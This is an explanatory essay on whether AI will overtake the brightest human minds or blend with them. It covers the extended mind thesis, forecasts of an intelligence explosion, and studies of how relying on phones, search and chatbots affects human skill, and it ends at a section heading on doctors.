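# Will AI surpass the brightest human minds, or blend with them?

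## What the question asks and the two main answers

Most people with a smartphone no longer memorise phone numbers. They use navigation apps to pick routes and search engines to find facts they once had to remember or look up on paper. Since the early 2020s, people have also used artificial intelligence (AI) models for some of their reasoning, such as finding the fault in a program, weighing two job offers or making sense of a blood test. People now do part of their thinking with the help of machines, and the machines keep improving. Two opposed conclusions have been drawn from this.

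According to the blending argument, information technology is becoming part of human thinking, so AI will raise human intelligence rather than overtake it. If so, the most capable thinker on any hard problem will still include a person. According to the sharp-break argument, AI will pass human ability abruptly and by a wide margin, whatever tools people use. In that case, even someone with the best tools will have little to add to what the AI does alone.

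### The two arguments in steps

People usually offer the blending argument as a remark and leave the reasoning out. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave a typical version in an interview from the early 2010s, Qualcomm's *The Man-Machine Merger*. Smartphones and computers, he said, are "brain extenders", tools outside the body that are "nonetheless part of who we are", and people are already merging with intelligent machines. That much describes the present. Getting from there to the claim that AI will not overtake people takes at least five premises:

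1. A tool outside the skull can be part of a person's mind, so that what the tool does counts as the person's own thinking.
2. People keep the abilities they need while they rely on such tools.
3. In joint work the person adds something that the AI lacks, so that the two together do better than the AI alone.
4. Brain and machine can exchange information fast enough for the person's contribution to go on mattering.
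5. People keep pace as AI improves, even once AI does much of the improving.

Therefore AI will raise human intelligence and will not overtake it.

Only the premise about what belongs to a mind is philosophical. It is the extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998, and it bears on who gets credit for a piece of thinking. It supports the conclusion less than one might expect. Suppose an AI model on someone's phone writes a proof that its owner cannot follow. A broad view of what belongs to a mind might let the owner claim the proof, but nobody would take this as a sign that people had kept up with AI. Even if the phone is only a tool, its owner might still catch mistakes that the AI misses. The other four premises concern performance, and experiments and the historical record can provide evidence for or against them.

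The sharp-break argument also breaks up into steps:

1. There will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
2. Such AI will be better than people at designing AI, so each generation will build a more capable successor (the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965).
3. This will happen fast, over a few years at most.
4. People who work with AI will not keep up, because the human half of the partnership is slow and hard to upgrade.

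Therefore AI will pass human ability abruptly and by a wide margin, whatever tools people use.

Chalmers (2010) carefully defended the first two premises in *The Singularity*, but he was much less precise about speed. In his argument, each stage arrives "soon after" the last, which he took to mean "within decades", though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still expect a change slow enough to live through and adapt to, so the claim that the change will be abrupt needs a separate defence.

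Chalmers doubted that enhanced people could keep up with AI. Biological tissue processes information at limited speed, and the brain's layout may also limit what it can think. He suspected that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion", after which either enhancement would dispense with the core or wholly new systems would take over.

### What "surpass" means

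Chalmers distinguished three levels. He used "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term to mean a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions of superintelligence require a large margin over humans, and Bostrom's also excludes a machine that is unbeatable at only one thing.

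Deciding which abilities an AI must surpass us in is harder than deciding by how much. Chalmers assumed, as a simplification, that a single scale of intelligence applies to every system, then showed that his argument could do without it. The argument needs only some particular ability, such as programming, that can be used to improve itself and that raises other abilities as it grows. Those other abilities might include calculation but not wisdom. He also measured intelligence wholly by behaviour, so a machine can surpass people on his terms whether or not it is conscious.

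The lower levels of AI ability are no easier to define. *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that people differ so much in any given kind of mental work that there is no one "human level", and that abilities that go together in people may occur separately in AI. *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the standard at AI that has the generality separating humans from chimpanzees and is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans. By that standard, an AI could surpass people and still do worse than them at some tasks.

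As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled mathematical problems that had defeated specialists for decades. AI's abilities are uneven, though. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* described systems that outperform the smartest humans in some very hard intellectual competitions as "still spikey". So "AI has surpassed people" is already true of some tasks and false of others. The sensible reading of the overall claim is that AI working alone does reliably better than people in nearly every field of mental work, though this doesn't specify which people it must outperform.

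### Whom to compare the AI with

Whether AI surpasses the brightest human minds can depend on whether those people have no tools, the tools of 2010, or the best AI now available.

Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, observed in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that anyone who gets by in modern society is already "augmented" by artifacts, language, methods and training. To show how much even a simple artifact matters, he tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and larger when he hurried. He reasoned that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept its records differently, and that the labour of calculating and writing out long arguments would have discouraged new ideas.

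Comparing AI with people who have no tools also makes the contest too easy for the machine. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers better than almost anyone can in their head, but nobody concludes that calculators have surpassed humanity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge guessed that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. If the unaided person is the standard, people with computers had probably passed it before most homes had the web.

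Chalmers stipulated that the baseline for human intelligence stays at "current human standards", meaning those of 2010, and that systems with nonbiological parts in their thinking, such as people with brain implants or technologically extended minds, count as artificial. A person and an AI system who worked together well enough would therefore count as AI+. If blending were very successful, Chalmers would say that AI+ had arrived and Kurzweil would say that people had become smarter, but they would be describing the same event. It is not obvious which tools belong in Chalmers's baseline, though, because people in 2010 already carried phones and used search engines, and on the extended mind thesis some of them were already technologically extended.

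A fixed baseline is useful for measuring progress since 2010, but it cannot settle which side is right, because both expect some system to surpass it. They disagree about whether that system will need to include a person. Testing this requires comparing AI working alone with a person using the best current AI.

This demanding comparison has begun to appear in public debate. *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026) reported a warning from OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that superintelligent systems can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI assistance. If superintelligence means that, its arrival would refute the blending argument by definition.

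When a person working with an AI is compared with the same AI working alone, the person can always hand over the whole task and pass on the result unchanged. The assisted person therefore need never do worse than the AI, and can do so only by overruling correct answers or slowing the work. A tie counts against the blending argument, because it means that the person no longer adds anything and the AI has overtaken them as far as the thinking is concerned.

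### Lasting partnership, gradual overtaking, abrupt overtaking

There are three outcomes to consider, although much of the debate assumes that one of the two arguments must be right. In a lasting partnership, people working with AI continue to do better than AI alone, however good the AI becomes. In a gradual overtaking, they do better for a time, but AI alone then catches up and moves ahead in one field after another, over many years or decades. In an abrupt overtaking, AI goes from behind to far ahead so quickly that people working with AI do better than AI alone only briefly or not at all.

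Bostrom roughly classifies the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence as slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. AI can overtake people abruptly by the standards of schools, careers and legislation and still do so far more slowly than "fast" on this scale.

The blending argument is true only if the partnership between people and AI lasts, and the sharp-break argument is true only if AI overtakes people abruptly. If AI overtakes people gradually, both conclusions are false. If programmers or doctors do better work today with AI than AI does without them, that fits a lasting partnership and the early years of a gradual overtaking equally well. A forecast that AI will one day work without human help counts against the blending argument, but doesn't by itself show whether there will be a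 sharp break. The outcome can also differ by field, with people redundant in one kind of work and indispensable in another.

### From Licklider to Kurzweil

Gradual overtaking is the oldest of these positions in the literature on computers as partners, though J. C. R. Licklider, who held it, is famous for the partnership. Licklider, a psychologist who became a computer scientist, tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think: searching, calculating, plotting graphs. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed giving that work to machines. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. The two would live together like the fig tree, which needs an insect to pollinate it, and the insect, which needs the tree for food.

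Licklider did not think the symbiosis would last forever. People would supply the goals and motivations "at least in the early years", and he was ready to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He expected "a fairly long interim" before then, in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider concluded that this left about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

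He also saw that working with a machine does not always make people more capable. In some large automated systems of his day, human operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and refused to call them symbiotic. An office worker today who spends the day approving what an AI model has written could be part of a symbiotic system or a humanly extended machine.

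Two years later, Engelbart wrote less about the eventual outcome and more about what becomes more intelligent. On his account, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained human together with artifacts, language and methods, and he was not trying to raise native human intelligence. To illustrate, he imagined a cheap look-up device, small enough to carry, on which a practised user could find any dictionary definition in under three seconds, and he asked how it would affect vocabulary, schooling and the running of organisations. Phones have since made such a device real. His account also allows for a possibility he did not pursue, that the system keeps improving while the human does a shrinking share of its work.

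Vinge combined the idea of amplification with the idea of a sharp break. He listed several ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence, including an interface between computer and user so intimate that the user "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". He called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it very likely much easier than building AI from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. But he thought it would still lead to the singularity, his word for the point at which superhuman intelligence drives progress beyond what people can predict or control. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. On this view, amplified people could start the break themselves, and people who weren't amplified would still be left behind.

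Kurzweil, now the best-known advocate of merging, expects AI to overtake people before they merge with it, although readers often take him to be promising that AI will not leave people behind. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, he writes that AI "is not an alien invasion" but is "evolving from within us". He expects AI to reach human level and "immediately soar past" it by 2029. He expects blood-cell-sized robots to link the upper layer of the brain to digital neurons in the cloud in the late 2030s, and human intelligence to expand a millionfold by 2045. AI would therefore be ahead of people without such a link for most of a decade. This order could not easily be reversed, since Publishers Weekly's review of the book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes him as expecting people to engineer the interfaces "aided by superhuman AI".

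Even in a merger, the human part might not have much to do. In the Qualcomm interview, Kurzweil expected the non-biological portion of intelligence to become a billion times greater than the biological portion. He calls the result an enhanced person, but whether the biological portion would still improve it is a separate question.

Chalmers has contributed to both answers. With Clark he wrote "The Extended Mind", which gave the blending argument its philosophical basis, and twelve years later he wrote *The Singularity*, one of the most careful academic defences of the intelligence explosion. He treated the two ideas as compatible. *The Singularity* describes the extended mind as one possible route to greater-than-human intelligence, in which a brain in "an ever more sophisticated environment" has abilities far beyond those of a brain on its own.

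## When a tool counts as part of a mind

The claim that a tool can be part of a person's mind goes back to *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). The paper begins with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds for a quarter turn, or press a button to rotate it on screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit.

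Clark and Chalmers also considered a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They thought the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same computation, so they saw no reason to treat it differently just because it sits outside the head. Their rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that if something in the world does a job that people would readily count as part of a cognitive process "were it done in the head", it is part of that process.

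The notebook belongs to Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. Otto and a woman called Inga each hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there, while Otto looks up the address in his notebook and does the same. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since people hold most of their beliefs in memory without thinking about them. By the same reasoning, Otto believed it before he opened the notebook.

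Otto uses his notebook as routinely as Inga uses her memory. Nobody explains Inga's trip by saying that she believed the address was in her memory, and saying that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook adds an equally unnecessary step. Clark and Chalmers allowed that conscious experience, unlike such beliefs, might depend on the brain alone.

### Four conditions and four tools

A guidebook that Otto consults once would not be part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers identified four features that set his notebook apart. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant. He can easily get at the information in it. He believes what he reads there without further thought. And the information is there because he consciously accepted it at some point. They were unsure whether a belief requires the last feature, since people might acquire beliefs subliminally, but they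 thought the other three crucial.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Phone contact list | Search engine | AI chatbot in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Passes | Passes for anyone who no longer memorises numbers | Usually fails: people often act, or say "I don't know", without searching | Passes only for heavy users, and often only for one kind of task |
| Easy access | Passes, except in the shower or the dark | Passes while the battery lasts | Mostly passes, though the user must word a query and pick a result | Passes for quick questions, less clearly for long tasks |
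| Automatic endorsement | Passes | Passes | Fails for anyone who compares sources | Passes for trusting users, fails for careful ones |
| Past endorsement | Passes: Otto wrote the entries | Passes for numbers the owner saved, fails for imported ones | Fails, except for pages the user has already read and accepted | Fails for new answers, passes for facts the user asked it to remember |

A phone can still count as part of a mind if its battery sometimes dies, just as Inga's memory still counts when she sleeps. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail on several counts unless the user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". In 1998 that described a few enthusiasts. Reliance and ease with the technology are now common, which leaves trust as the main obstacle. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark judged that mobile access to Google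 would fail the criterion of automatic endorsement.

Whether a chatbot can hold a person's beliefs depends a lot on whether past endorsement is required, meaning that the person must have already accepted the information. If it isn't required, someone who always asks the chatbot and always trusts it already believes whatever it would say about Portuguese tax law, even if they have never thought about the subject, which is hard to accept. If it is required, the chatbot can hold few of a person's beliefs, because people mostly use chatbots for things they haven't worked out yet.

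This doesn't exclude the chatbot entirely, because the four conditions concern stored beliefs. The Tetris button stores none and qualifies by doing part of the task. A chatbot that finds the fault in a program also does part of the task, and if brain tissue did the same, everyone would call it thinking. But a colleague who finds the fault would pass this test too. Clark and Chalmers accepted that one person's mental states could partly consist of another's, but only with a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. The case for the chatbot therefore again depends largely on trust.

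### Causing a thought and being part of it

Adams and Aizawa make the best-known objection in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to conclude that an object is part of someone's thinking because it interacts closely with the thinker. They illustrate this with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to the mathematician. They also point out that nerves act on muscles all the time, yet nobody takes the nerves to be part of the muscles. The philosopher Robert Rupert has likewise argued that thinking can depend heavily on outside objects without including them.

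Adams and Aizawa want to decide what is part of thinking by a "mark of the cognitive", something that sets cognitive processes apart from all others. They admit that psychology has no settled theory of what that mark is. They propose that cognition must involve content whose meaning does not come from convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because English speakers use those marks that way, whereas nobody had to agree on what the states of Inga's brain mean. They add that brains and tools process information on different principles.

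Clark replied that the notebook doesn't think on its own, but neither does a single neuron, and that each matters for the job it does in the larger system. On convention, he pointed out that a person can solve a logic puzzle by picturing overlapping circles, which is surely thinking even though the meaning of the overlap is a convention. Adams and Aizawa answered that convention settles what circles on paper mean, but that this doesn't show how a mental image of them gets its meaning. As for different principles, Clark suspected that processes inside the brain differ from one another as much as they differ from those that run through a notebook.

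Adams and Aizawa are right that close interaction alone does not make a tool part of a mind. A stone that someone carries everywhere and trusts implicitly is not part of that person's memory. But Otto's notebook also does the job that memory does for Inga. The remaining dispute is whether something counts as cognitive because of the job it does or the mechanism it uses, and it is hard to see what experiment could settle that. One of Adams and Aizawa's supporting arguments has become weaker. They listed personal computers and cell phones among devices that cannot process language or recognise faces as the brain can, and took these failures as signs of a different kind of processing. Phones now do both. They may still do so differently from the brain, but showing that requires other evidence.

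Later defenders of the extended mind stopped insisting that tools work like the brain. On the complementarity view, a tool can belong to a thinking system because it does what the brain does badly. Otto's written notes have an advantage over memories because they don't drift or merge with one another. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark on inner and outer contributions that are "typically highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". The complementarity view suits AI much better than a comparison with memory does. It also comes closer to supporting the argument that AI will blend with human minds, as long as the person keeps contributing something different and useful.

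### Trusting a chatbot, and checking it

Clark has since applied his view to AI models. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and he wants people to judge the threats and promises of AI with that in mind. He does not assume that every hybrid is good. According to *Extending minds with generative AI*, a podcast episode about the article, he thinks the effect of AI depends on how people build it into their thinking, and that users need a skill he calls "extended cognitive hygiene".

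Others doubt that a chatbot can qualify at all, because its answers need checking. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that Otto does not fact-check his notebook. Large language models, the AI behind chatbots, tend to sound confident whether or not they are right, so a sensible user doesn't accept their answers automatically. A well-used model is therefore "consulted, not extended". Margondai and colleagues prefer to call these systems "AI extenders", José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term for tools whose output the user need not accept automatically.

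That works for sensible users, but the condition is about what people do, whether or not they should. *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper on building a digital assistant for civil rights archives, cites earlier work in which citations made people trust a chatbot's answers significantly more, even when the citations were random. People who trust answers on that basis may well meet the endorsement condition. Awkwardly, the less someone checks a chatbot, the better their claim that it is part of their mind. Being part of a mind evidently doesn't guarantee quality, since false memories are part of people's minds too.

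Clark's call for hygiene seems to conflict with his own condition, if hygiene means closely examining what the tool supplies. Users could satisfy both by checking the tool thoroughly beforehand and then trusting it for the jobs it does well, as people do with calculators. This is harder with a chatbot, which may be reliable on one question and wrong on the next, and which its maker can alter without the user noticing. The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a related worry about notebooks and diaries, which sit in a shared space where other people can tamper with them, so users have reason to stay on guard. Clark conceded the danger but denied that people treat everything they perceive so warily.

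### A tool that makes suggestions

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the usual conditions were built around passive objects like Otto's notebook, and fail when the object can produce ideas of its own. One supposed sign of a well-integrated tool is that the user stops noticing it. They describe a smart tennis racket that corrects the player's swing. The player may feel completely at one with the racket, but some of the good shots come from corrections the player didn't choose or even notice.

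Their alternative is "midtended" cognition, a term that Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) had used in *Transforming Agency* for a kind of agency between a person's own intentions and the use of a tool. For example, a speaker at a conference might be searching for a word to describe the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing when a colleague offers "abstruse," and the speaker adopts it as the word they wanted. An AI system that completes a sentence as someone types can supply words in the same way. Formally, midtention occurs when a person X makes something, Z, with the help of a generative system Y, what Y generates becomes a constituent of X's intentional making of Z, and X keeps some sense of agency or authorship over Z.

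Ordinary chatbot use mostly falls outside this definition. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo rank joint work by how finely the person's and the AI's contributions are interwoven. People who exchange whole paragraphs or pictures with an AI are having a conversation, as they would with a co-author. Midtention begins at a finer grain, with single words or notes, and at the finest grain brain and machine would be joined at the level of neurons. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also rank systems by how much context they use, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever read or written.

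In 2024, programmers using code completion could be cited as a partial case of midtention. A programmer who now hands an AI agent a day's work and reviews the result is further from midtention, because they exchange work in much larger pieces. More capable AI can thus loosen the coupling between person and tool, whereas talk of blending suggests that it would tighten.

Feeling like the author is also weak evidence of having contributed much. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge that people may adopt an AI's suggestion out of laziness, or because they fear their own standards are lower than the machine's. Someone who accepts every suggestion for those reasons could still feel like the author.

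### Whose mind is being extended

Everyone in these examples assumes the person is at the centre and the machine is the extension. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) reversed these roles in *ChatGPT, extended*. They built a chatbot, Digital Andy, that answers questions in Clark's name using a database of 58 of his publications, and asked whether the database was part of the AI's extended memory.

They concluded that it probably wasn't, though they did not all agree on how much weight to give the main reason, which was that Otto decides to open his notebook, while Digital Andy's language model does not decide to search the database. A separate program does the search and passes the results to the model. However, Smart and colleagues noted that this difficulty does not arise for newer models, which can decide for themselves when to search or call on other software.

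If an AI agent can be the centre of an extended system, a person could be one of the resources it calls on. Imagine an agent that plans a project, runs the calculations and occasionally asks an employee to confirm a detail. The employee is always available and answers quickly, and the agent usually believes the answers. By the standards that count Otto's notebook as part of his mind, the employee might be part of the agent's. The agent would then literally be what Licklider called a "humanly extended machine". People and AI would have blended, but hardly in the way that proponents of blending promise.

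### From "part of us" to "not ahead of us"

*Instrumental succession* calls the merger of humans and AI "a present reality". Suppose that is right, and that an AI model meets every condition for being part of the mind of Ana, a programmer. Ana can then take credit for the faults the model finds in her code.

Now suppose that the model alone finds 90 faults out of 100. With Ana, the total might rise to 95 if she spots some that it misses, or fall to 85 if she wrongly dismisses some of its findings. If she just passes on its answers, the total stays at 90. The model could be part of her mind in all of these cases, so we can't infer from its being part of her mind which case we are in. Being part of her mind also doesn't make the model less capable without her, since a copy running at another firm with nobody at the keyboard still finds 90.

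Ana might also learn from the model and become a better programmer, but that would not show that she had kept up with it. Scientific American reported that human Go players made better decisions after AI beat their champions, though maybe not enough to beat the best programs consistently.

Clark and Chalmers observed that removing the external part of a coupled system lowers its performance, as removing part of the brain would. To test the blending argument, we would remove the person instead. This test was unnecessary in 1998, because Otto's notebook and the Tetris button did nothing without a user. An AI agent can keep working without its user, so researchers can measure how much difference the user's absence makes.

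## What relying on phones, search and chatbots does to human ability

The blending argument also assumes that people keep the abilities they need while they rely on their tools. Taking the AI away from Ana, the programmer, would test this. Suppose she has let the model find the faults in her code for two years. She used to catch some of the faults it missed, but by now she may have become worse at that, or better, or stayed the same.

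Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use something outside their heads to reduce the mental work of a task. Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, counts notes, reminders, calculators and web searches as ordinary examples, and sees a problem only when people offload work they need to do themselves to learn or judge.

### How handing over a task can cost a skill

Someone splitting a restaurant bill seven ways decides whether to do the division in their head or on a phone, partly according to how good they think they are at division. The phone saves them effort and gives the right answer, but they miss one round of practice. Missing one is trivial, but the missed practice adds up over ten years. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary of the research, people who offload a task do better at the time, but are later worse at remembering or doing the same thing unaided.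 People also often misjudge their own abilities when they decide what to offload.

Performance with a tool and ability without it can therefore move in opposite directions, and a student can get better marks while learning less.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skill, distinguishes deskilling, which is losing an ability, from never-skilling, which is never developing it. A taxi driver who learned the city before satellite navigation may get rusty and then recover, but one who has always followed the app has no earlier skill to recover. The review also separates offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. An engineer who multiplies on a calculator offloads a task, while a child who does multiplication homework on one misses the practice the homework was meant to provide.

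### Search engines, satellite navigation and calculators

In 2011 the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember a fact less well when they expect to be able to look it up later. The study became a standard reference for the idea that search engines weaken memory. Margondai and colleagues note that parts of it have since repeatedly failed to replicate, including in the Social Sciences Replication Project of 2018. The study is therefore no longer good evidence that search engines affect memory, though they may still do so.

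The evidence on satellite navigation is somewhat better because it includes a study that followed the same people over time instead of testing them once. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that habitual users had worse spatial memory of the kind that depends on the hippocampus, a brain region, and that it declined more steeply over three years. But the drivers chose for themselves how much to use navigation, so other differences between heavy and light users could explain part of the decline.

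Calculators seem to have done no such harm, and a pupil using one still has to work out which sum to do. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 classroom studies and found that pupils who used calculators improved in both calculation and problem solving. A later analysis of 54 studies had the same result.

Airline pilots have relied on automation for longer than most people. When it goes wrong, they need to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened these other abilities.

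The largest body of evidence comes from Benge and Scullin (2025), which combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Using a computer might keep the mind active, but cognitive decline may also reduce technology use, as when a person whose memory is starting to fail gives up on a confusing phone. People with more money and education also tend to own more devices and stay healthier. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, so this association can't settle the cause. Even if technology did protect these people, they had learned to read, calculate and find their way long before they had smartphones, so the result tells us little about someone who has had a chatbot since the age of twelve.

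Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might affect human ability differently than calculators have, because earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while a chatbot can also compose an argument or a solution. They treat this as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

### Students who learn less and students who learn more

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis on nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-prepared hints but withheld solutions, which largely removed the harm (*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, 2026). The practice and the exam took place in the same 90-minute session,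 so the result reflects how well students learned that day's lesson, not whether they lost skills they already had.

Two larger studies cover years of ordinary schoolwork. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county to compare the marks of pupils before and after they took up AI with the marks of pupils who never did. After about six months, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18 per cent and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 per cent. Pupils who had used AI for two years or more scored 24 per cent lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18 per cent lower on the college one.

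About four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils without AI, which suggests that the AI was doing the homework for them. The losses in exam results were mainly among these pupils. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results.

These pupils chose whether to use AI and reported when they had started. A pupil who lost interest in school might take up AI and stop studying in the same month. But Strömberg and colleagues point out that users and non-users had almost identical scores beforehand, and that only five pupils without AI ever had a fall that large. The fall in monthly exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations, or roughly half that on the scale most other studies use. Either figure is very large for education research, and other researchers should confirm it elsewhere before anyone relies on the exact number.

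Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found a smaller loss using records from ALEKS, an American mathematics platform whose owner employs four of the five researchers. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students must solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. The fall was similar among high-school students, but there was none among ten-year-olds.

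Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at college placement tests. Students' odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25 per cent in supervised tests but rose by 85 per cent in unsupervised ones. The data are consistent with a supervised fall of anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. Cheating with AI would push the two results in opposite directions, and it is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the student body that would do the same. However, the researchers never observed AI use directly, and the study times and test results came from different groups of students.

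A trial published in October 2026, Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had the opposite result. The researchers gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen half use AI. In a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored an average of 7 percentage points higher than the others, who got 56 per cent right. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking in the test accounts for about a fifth of that gain. A week later the lead was 4 points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

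Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found a modest average benefit of 0.19 standard deviations. In 2026 Springer Nature retracted an earlier, widely cited analysis of 51 studies that had reported "large positive" effects of ChatGPT on learning, after concerns about the analysis's reliability, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

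Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the students did with the time AI saved. The undergraduates had 35 minutes with or without AI, and they earned more if they did well. With AI, they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things, and only 9 per cent simply had it do the work. The Chinese pupils, however, could finish early and do something else. Contractor and Reyes make this point themselves and do not conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning. Many students will learn less because they have a chatbot, even though it can be a good tutor.

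### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

Adults show a similar split. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Two of them used fraction problems. In the better controlled of these, about half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for eleven problems. They then lost access to it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had used the AI sidebar solved 71 per cent of these final problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked without it.

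The loss fell on people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers, about 60 per cent of the group given access to it, including those who didn't use it. They solved 65 per cent of the problems and skipped more, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. The two kinds of user had done about equally well on a test at the start, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways. Participants also got the same pay whether or not they tried. A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget how to do fractions, and the drop may partly reflect lost motivation.

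Experiments from August 2026 also had mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who asked a simulated AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. Their later performance depended more on how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves than on how often they had asked for help. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports no harm after researchers removed the AI, and less educated adults who had been given the AI still did modestly better than those who hadn't. However, the follow-up questions came right after the task and were about that same task, so people could have done well by remembering the solution, without gaining a lasting skill.

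In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used, and gave a random half an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average completion times of about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

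The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted that in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
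| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, people who kept thinking while using AI scored about as well as people without it, or better, and took only a few minutes longer than those who pasted in the code. The group that used AI to fix errors scored lowest and took the longest.

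A much weaker study, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at MIT, measured electrical activity in the brains of 54 people while they wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with neither. Connections between brain areas were weakest in the chatbot group, and in the first session 83 per cent of that group could not accurately quote from the essay they had just finished. Margondai and colleagues call the study suggestive at most, and cite a published critique of its analysis and reporting. Even if the results are correct, they mainly show that people who let a chatbot write for them do less work and remember less of the text. To find out whether using a chatbot had made people worse writers, the researchers would have had to compare their unaided writing before and after a long period of use.

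### Doctors who already had the skill

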